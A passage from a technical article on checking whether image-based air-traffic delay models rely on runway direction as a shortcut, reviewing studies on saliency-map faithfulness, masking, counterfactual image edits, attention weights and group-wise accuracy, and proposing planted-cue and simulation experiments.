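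The maps usually highlighted the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel mattered at a time step, nearly all the channels at that step tended to score highly. The results depended more on the network than on the attribution method, and many maps were little better than a random ranking.

A map that leaves out part of the block may still be faithful, because the network can classify an example using the rest of the block. Highlighting channels that contain only independent noise is stronger evidence that a map is unfaithful.

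The maps improved when Ismail and colleagues treated the whole series as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network. They warn against taking this as advice to convert time series into images, since that often makes the model less accurate. The result is still mildly encouraging for models that already process traffic as images.

They also proposed a correction that scores moments and channels separately. It masks each time step and measures how much the map changes, then masks each channel and does the same for the time steps that mattered. The final score is the product:

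$$\text{score}_{i,t} = \Delta_i^{\text{channel}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$$

For input gradients on a temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was always in the same place and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The maps were still far from accurate. At LaGuardia, a map that failed in a similar way would correctly pick out the last five minutes but not show whether positions or speeds had mattered.

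### The planted answer and the model's answer

These benchmarks rely on the model using the planted information. Baer (2026) warns in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, that a model may instead use an accidental difference between the classes, such as a slightly different average.

In one test, *AnchorMoE* (2026) inserts a short pattern that defines the class and adds a weak offset, which also depends on the class, across the whole of one channel. Only the pattern counts as correct. The offset resembles runway direction because it is faint at any one point but present throughout. If a network learned to use the offset as a shortcut, the test would penalise a map for faithfully showing it.

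Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by taking the correct answer from the trained model. They use artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and feet. Much as in occlusion, they measure each part's importance by removing it and recording the change in the model's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is familiar to the model. Their black-and-white silhouette version resembles a traffic grid of occupied and empty cells. They tested nine attribution methods across silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and report significant limitations.

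Removing one part of the image at a time can miss a model's reliance on runway direction. Suppose a model predicts 12 minutes of delay whenever the departures, the arrivals or the taxiing aircraft indicate westward flow. Removing any one of these groups doesn't change the prediction, because the other two still reveal the direction. Each group therefore gets an importance of zero, even though the model relies entirely on direction. An analyst would have to remove all three together to see the 12 minutes disappear.

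A map's accuracy can also vary between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted patterns that were stronger or longer in one class than in the other. In seven of eight datasets, the maps located the pattern better for the class where it was stronger or longer. The team also scored the maps by altering the highest-ranked moments and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. This second score was often better for the opposite class, and it correlated only weakly with the first. Long traffic queues might be easier to locate than short ones, so it would be sensible to report congested and uncongested hours separately.

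### Finding a cue by combining many maps

A cue that is hard to see in one saliency map may be easier to see across many. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a spike at the first time point of every training example in one class and left the test data unchanged. On one dataset, this reduced test accuracy from 90% to 49%. A clear effect appeared in 24 of 40 public datasets.

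For each class, the team averaged the gradients of the loss at each time point over all the training examples, and took absolute values to get $\delta_t$. The score is the share of the total that falls on the highest point:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_t \delta_t}{\sum_t \delta_t}$$

With a threshold of 0.15, the score identified the planted class in 19 of the 24 affected datasets and gave no false alarms on the 24 clean models. But the highest clean score was 0.146, just below the threshold, and Ibarra and colleagues don't describe choosing the threshold on separate data, so new datasets might well produce some false alarms. The score rises when the gradients concentrate on a single point, so it suits a spike but would probably miss runway direction, which spreads the gradients over the image.

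In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used cues that occur naturally in recordings. They paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs with it, such as birds with wind. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips of the target sound with the companion and another on clips without it. They then tested both classifiers on both types of clip.

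The table gives recall averaged over target and non-target clips, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much more the first classifier's recall drops than the second's when the companion is absent.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: recall with → without it | Trained without companion: recall with → without it | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
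| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | 0.173 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | 0.093 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | 0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | 0.268 |

The team counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse without the companion. By this standard, the classifiers learned all five shortcuts except the clock.

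The evidence is weakest for birds. The first classifier's recall fell by 0.176 without wind, but the second, which had never trained on the windy bird clips, also lost 0.083, so the bird clips without wind may be harder. The first classifier's extra drop of 0.093 is suggestive, but the margins of error on the individual figures are about 0.05 to 0.08.

To explain the classifiers, the team masked short segments of each clip and estimated how much each segment affected the output. They kept the most important tenth of the segments and used six audio-language models to describe them. A language model then combined the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring concepts, and the team kept the concepts that at least three of the six models had produced.

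The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts, with laughter and speech among the concepts it returned. For birds, it returned only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to connect that with wind. For dogs, it returned no concept related to clocks.

Bolaños and colleagues note that laughter and speech never appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained without them. However, they seem to have explained those classifiers with clips that didn't contain the companion sounds, in which case the concepts could hardly have appeared. The dog and clock pair is a better test for false alarms, because the clips contained clocks and the classifier did not seem to rely on them. The method raised no false alarm for that pair, but one pair can't establish how often false alarms occur.

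For traffic, an analyst could combine maps over many snapshots in the same way, or cluster similar maps. A bright eastern end in one map could indicate a queue. If that end is equally bright across hundreds of westward snapshots, regardless of queue length, it is more likely to indicate the runway direction.

### A planted runway direction

An airport could run a planted-cue experiment without drawing anything on its images. It only has to choose which hours to train on. At the invented airport, direction predicts congestion in 80% of the 1,000 hours. The analyst can raise this to 95% in one training set and lower it to 50% in another:

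| Hours | West, congested | West, uncongested | East, congested | East, uncongested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Biased training set | 114 | 6 | 6 | 114 |
| Balanced training set | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test set | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both training sets have 240 hours. Half the hours in each set are congested, and half use each runway direction, so the sets differ only in how strongly direction is correlated with congestion. The test hours should come from separate days, because neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical. A study of a real airport with several years of data could use much larger sets.

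The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Train ten networks on each set from different random starts, with the same architecture as the model of interest.
2. Divide the test hours into the 80 that fit the planted rule (congested when traffic flows west, uncongested when it flows east) and the 80 that break it. A network that uses only the direction gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong. A network that counts the queue should do about equally well on both.
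3. Keep the biased networks with a large gap between the groups and the balanced networks with a small one, using limits set in advance.
4. Compute maps of the same test snapshots for every network, with a range of queue lengths in each direction.
5. Give the maps to reviewers in random order, without saying which networks are biased or how many there are. Tell half the reviewers that runway direction may be a problem, and ask the others only whether they would trust the network to measure queues.

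Step 3 needs more data than the invented airport has. If a network is 80% accurate on both groups and each group has 80 hours, the measured gap in accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily arise by chance.

The reviewers should see the maps without the predictions, because a biased network's mistakes on the rule-breaking hours would reveal that it is biased. If all 20 networks remain, a reviewer who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Counting missed biased networks separately from balanced ones wrongly called biased is useful, because a reviewer who calls every network biased will catch all the biased ones.

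As a check, the analyst could train another group of networks on snapshots where the congested ones have a small square in the corner. If reviewers find the square but not the runway direction, the problem is the kind of cue. If they find neither, the problem may be the maps or the instructions. With a few dozen more networks of each type, the analyst could also train a classifier on the maps. If it succeeded where the reviewers failed, the maps would contain information that people can't see.

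In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues could inspect X-rays without a tag. That comparison isn't possible here because traffic is always flowing in some direction, so almost every snapshot contains the cue. This should help a reviewer who suspects the direction. For a reviewer who doesn't, the results for blur are the more relevant precedent, because the direction, like blur, has no outline of its own.

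### What would carry over to an ordinary model

The result would be evidence about an attribution method applied to one architecture and one airport's images. It would not show whether a model already in service relies on runway direction.

A failure in this experiment would be stronger evidence about ordinary models than a success. If reviewers couldn't recognise networks trained on a 95% link, there would be little reason to trust their approval of an ordinary model, which probably relies partly on direction and partly on the queue. Reviewers who did recognise those networks might still miss the weaker reliance on direction in an ordinary model. Repeating the experiment with links of 90% and 80% would show where detection begins to fail.

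Even the balanced networks may use runway direction, because distinguishing departures from arrivals requires it. Reviewers should therefore expect both types of network to respond to the runway ends. The experiment tests whether the maps reveal when a network uses direction as a substitute for congestion, so a reviewer who objects to any use of direction will wrongly flag the balanced networks.

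Choosing hours by direction and congestion can also change the mix of seasons, visibility and traffic volume. For example, the biased set contains very few uncongested westward hours, and those might have been the clear days. A network trained on it could learn to recognise traffic patterns typical of poor visibility as well as the direction. Matching the two training sets on weather, month and time of day can reduce this problem, but it makes the experiment less like ordinary training, where direction, weather and demand vary together and a model may rely on a little of each.

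## Experiments that change the traffic in the image

An analyst can find out what a model already in service relies on by changing its input and checking whether its output changes, which doesn't require a saliency map. If two traffic images differ in only one respect and the model's predictions for them differ, that one respect must be the cause, because the weights and the rest of the input stayed the same.

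If the edited image is unlike anything in the training data, the model's response may reflect how unusual the image is rather than how the model normally behaves. The analyst also needs to know how the edit would have changed the true outcome, because a prediction that changes along with the true outcome is not a fault.

### Painting over part of an image

The quickest way to edit an image is to paint part of it black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded how a convolutional network classified them. With half the squares black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the team blacked out the least important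 squares first.

The masking colour also affects explanations that depend on masking, such as those from LIME, which scores regions of an image by masking and unmasking them. When the team computed LIME explanations with eight different masking colours, those for the convolutional network agreed with each other little better than random explanations would.

Retraining the network on images with half the squares missing made its predictions much more stable. Using a vision transformer also helped, and it needed no retraining because the team could leave some of its image patches out altogether.

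A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) also relies on retraining. It masks the pixels that a map scores highest, trains a new network on the masked images and measures how much accuracy falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes it as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the unfamiliarity of masked images. But ROAR examines a new network, which can learn to use whatever information is left. If an analyst masked one runway end in every image, the new network could learn the direction from the other end, whether or not the original network used it.

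In many traffic images black means an empty cell, so blanking the eastern runway end replaces the queue with empty tarmac, which is a sign of eastward flow. With a transformer, leaving out the patches that cover that end comes closer to hiding it, because the network then receives neither aircraft nor empty tarmac from it. If the input covers 30 minutes, as at LaGuardia, the analyst also has to edit every minute and every channel. Otherwise aircraft will vanish between one minute and the next, or their speeds will remain in the input after the aircraft are removed.

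*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) illustrates how hard masking results are to interpret. The researchers located image regions that seemed to contain shortcuts or task-relevant features, then masked them. Masking the task regions reduced accuracy more than masking random regions in every case but one. But on a finer grid, random masking sometimes reduced accuracy more, and the researchers call their masking tests inconclusive.

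### Removing one aircraft from a radar image

An analyst who has the list of aircraft behind a traffic image can delete an aircraft from the list and redraw the image instead of painting over the aircraft. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Image-Based Representations for Air Traffic Complexity Estimation*, used this approach to test a model of traffic complexity. The team includes Yoon and Lee, who developed the Incheon trajectory model.

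The dataset contains 100,000 traffic situations generated with BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. Each situation covers a sector of 100 by 100 nautical miles with one route, two crossing routes or two merging routes. A 264 by 264 pixel image shows the routes as white lines and the aircraft as white blobs of equal size. Five more channels hold each aircraft's heading, speed, current altitude, requested altitude and vertical speed at the pixels of its blob. A vision transformer divides the image into 121 patches and predicts four components of complexity: density, convergence, divergence and insensitivity. Insensitivity is high when small changes of course or speed do little to reduce how fast two aircraft approach each other.

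The team calculated the true values from the positions and velocities of the aircraft. If $r_{ij}$ is the distance between aircraft $i$ and $j$, the density around aircraft $i$ is

$$\text{Dens}(i) = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-a\, r_{ij}/R}$$

where $R$ sets the distance scale and $a$ controls how fast the influence of neighbours fades. Convergence adds up the speeds at which neighbours approach, with the same weights, and divergence does the same for neighbours moving away. The sector's total is the sum over all its aircraft. On test data, the model explained more than 96% of the variance in each component.

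For the removal test, Kim and colleagues deleted one randomly chosen aircraft from each test situation, drew all six channels again, and recalculated both the true complexity and the model's prediction:

$$\Delta C = C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{removed}} \qquad\qquad \Delta \hat{C} = \hat{C}_{\text{original}} - \hat{C}_{\text{removed}}$$

For a perfect model, $\Delta \hat{C}$ would always equal $\Delta C$, so a line fitted to the points would have a slope of 1.

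| Component | Slope of predicted on true change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Convergence | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Divergence | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The model slightly overestimated changes in density and underestimated changes in the other two. At a slope of 0.84, a true fall of 0.50 in divergence corresponds to a predicted fall of about 0.42. The team attributes the underestimates to rare situations in which one aircraft has a large effect, since a model trained on few of them tends to predict values closer to the average.

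Every removal erases about the same number of white pixels, but the true change in density varies widely. Suppose aircraft A and B are close together, with a weight of 0.8 between them, and C is far from both, with a weight of 0.1 to each. The total density is $3 + 2(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 5$. Removing C leaves 3.6, a fall of 1.4, while removing A leaves 2.2, a fall of 2.8. A model that added a fixed amount for each aircraft would lower its prediction equally in both cases. Its predicted changes would form a flat band when plotted against the true changes, but the published points rise along the diagonal.

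The flat-band argument is weaker against a model that counts aircraft but applies a curved rule to the count. Because density depends on pairs, removing one aircraft from a group of ten usually lowers it more than removing one from a group of three. A model with a curved rule could learn this, and would produce a separate flat band for each number of aircraft, with higher bands for busier scenes. Together the bands could slope upwards. To match the published fit, though, the number of aircraft alone would have to explain about nine tenths of the variance in the true changes. That seems unlikely, especially for convergence, where a distant aircraft contributes almost nothing however busy the sector is. Plotting the results separately for each number of aircraft would show whether the model uses such a rule.

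Kim and colleagues left insensitivity out of the removal test because removing an aircraft changes the set of converging pairs, so they considered the values before and after removal not comparable. The simulator can calculate both values, however, so comparing the true and predicted changes seems possible. It would be a demanding test because removing an aircraft can raise or lower insensitivity.

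### One-way routes

The study is good evidence that the model responds to the relations between aircraft. It can't show whether the model relies on the direction of flow, because every route carries traffic in only one direction, so an aircraft's position determines its heading at most points on a route. The model could ignore the heading channel, learn which way traffic moves at each place, and still pass the removal test, since removing one aircraft doesn't change the headings of the others.

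Another simple test would be to reverse every aircraft's velocity without changing its position. Pairs that were closing would then separate at the same speed, and vice versa, so by definition the true convergence and divergence would swap values while the true density stayed the same. A model that had learned to infer headings from positions would make almost the same predictions as before.

Such a failure would show that the model can't be trusted with reversed traffic, but not that it would have learned the same rule from data with traffic in both directions. The analyst would have to train it on such data to find out. Kim and colleagues also recommend two-way traffic for future work, but their reason is that divergence in their data is mostly close to zero.

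### Whether attention matched the complexity

Kim and colleagues also wanted the model's attention weights to show a controller where the complexity comes from. The model uses a separate query for each component to collect information from the patches by attention. The team let these queries attend only to patches containing aircraft, then compared the final layer's attention with the true complexity of the aircraft in each patch. The table gives the rank correlation over all 121 patches.

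| Component | Queries attend to all patches | Queries attend only to aircraft patches |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Convergence | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Divergence | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Insensitivity | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The team takes the higher correlations as evidence that the restriction makes attention highlight the regions that contain the complexity, with a small loss of accuracy. However, empty patches have zero complexity by definition, and the restriction sets their attention to zero, so these shared zeros can dominate the correlation, as in the weight test.

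For density, where every aircraft scores at least 1, ten occupied patches would give a correlation above 0.99 however attention ranked them. The published figure of 0.81 is lower than this set-up seems to allow, possibly because a blob drawn across the border of two patches lets attention fall on both, while its complexity counts in only one. Either way, the figure is little evidence of whether attention identifies the right aircraft. Comparing only the occupied patches would be more informative.

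The check also compares attention with the true complexity, not with the model's own behaviour. Attention would be a faithful explanation if removing the aircraft with the most attention changed the prediction most, and the removal test could show whether it does.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, made this comparison for PlanT 2.0, a self-driving model that plans a speed and a path from a list of surrounding objects. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these limits because reordering the list could by itself cause changes almost that large.

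They tested three ways of combining the attention weights. Using only the last layer, as Kim and colleagues did, gave the worst results at every threshold. Summing the weights over all layers found 98.3% of relevant objects on straight single-lane roads, where the relevant object is usually the vehicle ahead. At intersections it found about 85% when there was one relevant object and about 48% when there were two. When this method singled out one object, removal confirmed the choice only about a quarter of the time on straight roads and half the time at intersections.

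The limits are fairly high, so some of the apparent false alarms may have had real but smaller effects. PlanT 2.0 also differs from the radar model, and last-layer attention might work better in a network with a dedicated query for each output. Still, the results are a good reason to run a removal test before accepting attention weights as an explanation.

### Moving the salient objects in a road scene

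Researchers changed road images to test saliency maps well before these studies. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) studied PilotNet, an NVIDIA convolutional network that takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command. Their saliency map averages the activations in each convolutional layer and multiplies the averages together, working down from the top layer to the image. It highlighted lane markings, other cars and the edges of roads.

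The map does not use the later layers, which convert the activations into a steering command, so a bright region need not affect the steering. To check whether it does, the team divided each image into the salient regions, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background. They then shifted the salient regions, the background, or the whole image sideways and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less.

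This was a real test because its result could have contradicted the map. But the team did not shift other regions of the same size for comparison, and cutting an image into moving and fixed parts leaves visible seams. Like the map, the test shows only where the important information is, so a similar experiment at an airport would not show whether a model was counting aircraft or recognising the runway direction.

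Recent studies edit road scenes more carefully. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used a generative image model to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes and fill the gap with plausible background. They measured how far each removal moved the average path planned by Alpamayo 1, a driving model. Removing traffic lights had a large effect for their size, as one would hope, but in one scene removing a tennis racket moved the path more than removing any other object.

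The driving model plans with some randomness, and the rankings were unstable across three random seeds. Fewer than 6% of objects kept exactly the same rank, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. The team concludes that the model rarely relies on a single object, but the instability could also mean that many of the differences between objects were no larger than the random variation. The team also replaced the input from every other camera with zeros, so the edited inputs were not entirely natural.

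Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, added controls that would be useful for traffic images. They removed a pedestrian from real street scenes and, separately, darkened the original scenes to look like night. The darkening should not change the correct plan. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, in 8.5% after the removal and in 89.9% after the darkening. The team also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road and estimated from the response to these patches that editing artefacts accounted for 5–17% of the removal effect.

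Across six driving models, removing the pedestrian had a larger effect on the plan than darkening the scene in only 4–23% of scenes. Even large changes to the plan were not necessarily helpful. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have passed within a metre of them. When the pedestrian was in view, the models clearly moved the plan away in only 15 of those cases. Measuring only whether the plan changed would not have revealed this.

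*Beyond the Leaderboard* compares the effect of the relevant edit with that of the irrelevant one. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests driving models that state a reason for their actions. It removes the object given as the reason and measures the change in the planned path relative to the change caused by blanking the camera. For traffic, the natural baseline for the response to a change of direction is the response to a change in the queue.

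### Simulating the opposite runway direction

When the analyst removes aircraft one at a time, the remaining aircraft still indicate the runway direction, so the analyst has to change every cue to the direction at once. Changing only one cue can also produce a false alarm, as it did with the suppressor variable.

Kim and colleagues' procedure of redrawing the image and recalculating the truth can be adapted for this purpose. With a simulator that covers the taxiways as well as the approaches, the test could run as follows:

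1. Choose a set of starting situations from the record, each with a schedule of arrivals and departures and a number of aircraft waiting to depart.
2. Simulate each situation with traffic flowing west and again with traffic flowing east. Keep the schedule, visibility, cloud and queue length the same, and let the simulator choose the taxi routes and positions that suit each direction.
3. Draw both images, including every channel and every earlier moment the model uses.
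4. Record the model's two predictions, $f_W$ and $f_E$.
5. Continue both simulations to find the true outcomes, $Y_W$ and $Y_E$, averaging over repeated runs because delays vary by chance.
6. Calculate the excess response:

$$\text{excess} = (f_W - f_E) - (Y_W - Y_E)$$

An excess near zero means the prediction changed about as much as it should have. For a model like LaGuardia's, which outputs the probability of a long taxi-out time, the true outcome is the share of runs in which taxi-out times exceed the threshold.

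Starting both runs with the same queue matters if one direction has less capacity. Otherwise, the same schedule would produce a longer queue in that direction, and a model that only counted aircraft would correctly predict more delay. The experiment can instead measure how much a change of direction affects delay in total by letting the queue develop freely.

If the model receives wind as an input, turning only the traffic can produce a combination that hardly ever appears in the training data, such as traffic flowing east in a strong westerly wind. Situations with light wind avoid this, because traffic could then flow in either direction. If the analyst turns the wind along with the traffic, the test measures the response to both.

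Reversing the direction alone is not a sufficient test, because a model can respond correctly to the direction while ignoring the queue. Suppose that at the invented airport each waiting aircraft adds two minutes of delay, and westward departures take three minutes longer because of a longer taxi route. The table compares changes in the true delay with changes in the predictions of four possible models. The middle column shows the change in minutes when the direction reverses from east to west with six aircraft waiting. The last column shows the change when the queue grows from three aircraft to six and the direction stays the same.

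| | East to west | Three to six waiting |
|---|---|---|
| True delay | +3 | +6 |
| Model that counts the queue only | 0 | +6 |
| Model that predicts 15 minutes for west, 12 for east | +3 | 0 |
| Model that predicts 15 minutes for west, 5 for east | +10 | 0 |
| Model that uses some of each | +8 | +3 |

The queue counter has an excess of −3 because it doesn't account for the longer taxi route. The model that predicts 15 or 12 minutes has no excess, but it doesn't use the queue. The next model uses westward flow as a marker of bad weather and overestimates the effect of direction by seven minutes. The last model is probably closest to what ordinary training would produce, and recognising it requires both columns.

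The average excess is a more useful summary here than the slope Kim and colleagues used for their results. If reversing the direction adds about three minutes in every situation, the true change hardly varies and a slope is close to meaningless. If the excess varies between situations with a standard deviation of four minutes, 100 independent situations give a standard error of 0.4 minutes, small enough to detect an exaggeration of one or two minutes.

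The simulated images also need a control, like the patches that Yang and colleagues pasted onto empty road. The analyst can take real snapshots, simulate the same traffic in the direction the airport used, and compare the model's predictions for the real and simulated versions. If those predictions differ by five minutes, a three-minute change when the direction is reversed means little. For the same reason, the main comparison should always be between two simulated images.

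The outcomes treated as true are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator underestimates the extra taxi time in one direction, a correct model will appear to exaggerate it. Comparing simulated and recorded taxi times for each direction would reveal the largest errors of this kind.

### Why a mirrored image is not enough

An analyst can reverse the direction of traffic by flipping the image left to right and converting the headings to match (270 degrees becomes 90, and 250 becomes 110). If the airport had a single west–east runway and a perfectly symmetrical layout, this would turn westward traffic into eastward traffic with the same queue and the same true delay.

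Few airports are likely to be that symmetrical. The flip moves aircraft as if the terminals and taxiways had moved too. If the terminal is near the airport's western end, a flipped aircraft leaving its gate appears near the eastern end, perhaps on grass. At LaGuardia, runway 13/31 crosses the grid diagonally, so a left–right flip would place its traffic along the opposite diagonal.

Heathrow is a subtler case because its two runways are parallel and run west to east. When traffic flows west, Heathrow uses one runway for landings and the other for take-offs, and swaps them at 3 pm. When traffic flows east, about 30% of the time, aircraft generally land on the northern runway and take off from the southern one. This pattern dates from the Cranford Agreement of 1952, which prevented most take-offs over a village at the eastern end of the northern runway. The government ended the agreement in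 2009, but the airport needs to alter the taxiways leading to the northern runway before it can also swap the runways when traffic flows east. It applied for planning permission in October 2024.

Suppose an analyst flips a snapshot of westward traffic in which departures are queuing for the northern runway. The flipped image shows eastward departures queuing for the northern runway, which under the existing pattern happens only in exceptional circumstances. Heathrow's record would contain almost no such images, so a strange prediction from a model trained on it would not be evidence that the model relies on direction. The true delay for the flipped image is also unknown, because the taxiways can't support that pattern of traffic. A simulation of eastward traffic would send the same departures to the southern runway.

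### Series drawn as charts

Some image models receive a chart instead of a picture of the airfield. For example, software can draw an airport's average taxi time in each hour of the day as a line chart and pass it to a convolutional network. The drawing style then adds cues that aren't in the data, such as the edges of bars or the thickness of a line.

*VEIL* (Sooraj, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chart style matters. They drew the series in 31 public datasets as line, area, bar and scatter charts of 128 by 128 pixels, and trained networks on each type with the same settings. Across the datasets, the best and worst chart types differed in accuracy by only 0.023, so accuracy gave little reason to suspect that style mattered.

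To compare what the networks had learned, the team used a network trained on one chart type to extract features from another type, then trained a simple classifier on those features. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, accuracy with a different chart type was between 0.64 and 0.94. On the Yoga dataset, it was 0.99–1.00 with the original type but 0.55–0.76 with the others. The team also measured the similarity between the networks' internal features directly, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical. Similarity was about 0.89 to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.44 to 0.69 on another.

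The team measures weak transfer with an index equal to 1 minus the average accuracy across different chart types. This index mixes sensitivity to style with task difficulty. If a network were 30% accurate on every chart type, including its own, the index would be 0.7 even though style made no difference. The highest value, 0.883, is for a dataset on which the best ordinary network was only 22.5% accurate.

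Sooraj and colleagues then tried to make the networks less sensitive to style by guiding their attention. They added a term to the training objective that penalises a network when its Grad-CAM map differs from a target map. They derived the target from the network's own maps instead of asking people to mark the important regions. For the best chart type in each dataset, accuracy rose in 20 datasets, fell in seven and stayed the same in four. The changes ranged from a loss of 36 percentage points to a gain of 38.

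The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because the network started at 43% on a two-class task. Several other baselines were also at or below 50%, so some of the gains may come from fixing networks that had barely learned anything. The Yoga baseline was 49.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect figures in the transfer test unless the two measured different things. The team found larger gains where its measures had indicated sensitivity to style, but it treats attention guidance as a diagnostic aid rather than a reliable remedy.

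The team also blurred lines, merged bars and faded points, and accuracy fell by different amounts for different chart types. They caution that this sensitivity does not prove the networks had learned a shortcut. The top edge of a bar is part of the drawing style, but it also marks the value, so a network that relies on it may be reading the chart correctly. Weak transfer is also ambiguous, because a network trained only on line charts has had no chance to learn how bars represent numbers.

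An analyst could run a milder version of the test on a model already in service by redrawing the same series with a slightly thicker line or a different colour. The numbers are the same, so the true outcome can't change, and any substantial change in the prediction is an error. The analyst could compare that change with the model's response to a real change in the series, as Yang and colleagues did with lighting and pedestrians.

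To test for reliance on runway direction, the analyst would have to simulate the day's traffic in the other direction and draw the new series in the original style. Redrawing the same data as another type of chart would not reveal this reliance. If taxi times jump by four minutes when the direction changes at noon, the jump appears in every chart type, and a network that uses it to recognise the direction could respond the same way to all of them.

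## Comparing predictions and maps across runway directions

An airport without a simulator can still test a model on its recorded traffic, because the records cover both runway directions. The analyst can't hold everything else constant, as in a simulation, but the images and delays are real.

### Four groups instead of two

The obvious check is to compare accuracy in the two directions. At the invented airport, that check finds nothing, because the direction rule is 80% accurate in each direction, just like a queue counter that is right 80% of the time. Separating congested from uncongested hours tells them apart:

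| Group | Hours | Direction rule correct | Queue counter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, congested | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| West, uncongested | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| East, congested | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| East, uncongested | 400 | 400 | 320 |

The direction rule is wrong in all 200 hours that break the usual pattern. Its accuracy averaged over the four groups is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Both figures are 80% for the queue counter.

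The analyst should also check how the model ranks the hours. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen congested hour gets a higher score than an uncongested one, with ties counting as half. For the direction rule, this measure has a value of 0.80 over the whole record. Within either direction, the rule gives every hour the same score, so the value falls to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

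The two checks catch different faults. A model might read the queue correctly 75% of the time and combine that reading optimally with the direction. In a westward hour, it puts the chance of congestion at 92% if the queue looks long and 57% if it looks short. Both are above 50%, so it calls every westward hour congested, and by the same logic it calls every eastward hour uncongested. Its results in the four groups are identical to the direction rule's, but its ranking score within each direction is 0.75 because it does use the queue. Another model might count the queue perfectly and then add ten minutes for westward flow. It would rank the hours well within each direction, and only a comparison of levels would reveal the extra ten minutes.

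For predictions in minutes, grouping the hours by queue length works better than grouping them by actual delay, because any imperfect model tends to underestimate the longest delays. The analyst can then compare the average prediction with the average delay for similar queues in each runway direction. This shows whether the model fails to use queue length or overstates the effect of direction. It doesn't show whether direction causes delay or is only a marker for something else that does. Comparing hours with similar visibility and season helps with that question, if the record contains enough of them.

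Medical researchers have made similar comparisons. Chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, often appear in X-rays of patients with the condition. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse when the researchers excluded images with drains. However, patients without drains may have milder cases, which are harder to recognise. Congestion could likewise be harder to recognise in eastward hours than in westward ones. An analyst can check this by testing how well a simple count of queuing aircraft predicts congestion in the same groups. If the count does just as badly in a group, that group is probably difficult for any method.

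High accuracy in a group can also mean that the group is easy to guess. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues predicted the number of aircraft in each of 1,534 airspace sectors over the United States. Accuracy was high in the busiest and quietest sectors and lowest in those with roughly 100 to 200 flights a day. The team attributes the high accuracy in the quietest sectors to the models simply predicting that no aircraft will come.

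### Splitting the record by wind episode

These comparisons need hours that the model has not seen, because a large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, showed this with a network trained to judge whether a small square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background revealed the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy in all four groups of training images, including the two rare groups of eight images each. On new images, split equally among the four groups, its accuracy averaged 51.1% and fell to 1.8% in the worst group.

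Splitting traffic snapshots at random puts snapshots from the same hours in both the training and test sets, so a network can do well on the test by memorising those hours. Runway direction usually persists for hours, because the weather systems that set the wind take hours to pass. If an analyst takes one snapshot a minute and assigns 80% to training at random, 96% of the test snapshots will have a training snapshot from one minute earlier or later. If each snapshot covers a 30-minute history, as at LaGuardia, it shares 29 of those minutes with that neighbour. A network that has memorised a rare congested morning with eastward flow will then get the test snapshots from that morning right, and the four-group comparison will wrongly suggest that the network relies on the queue.

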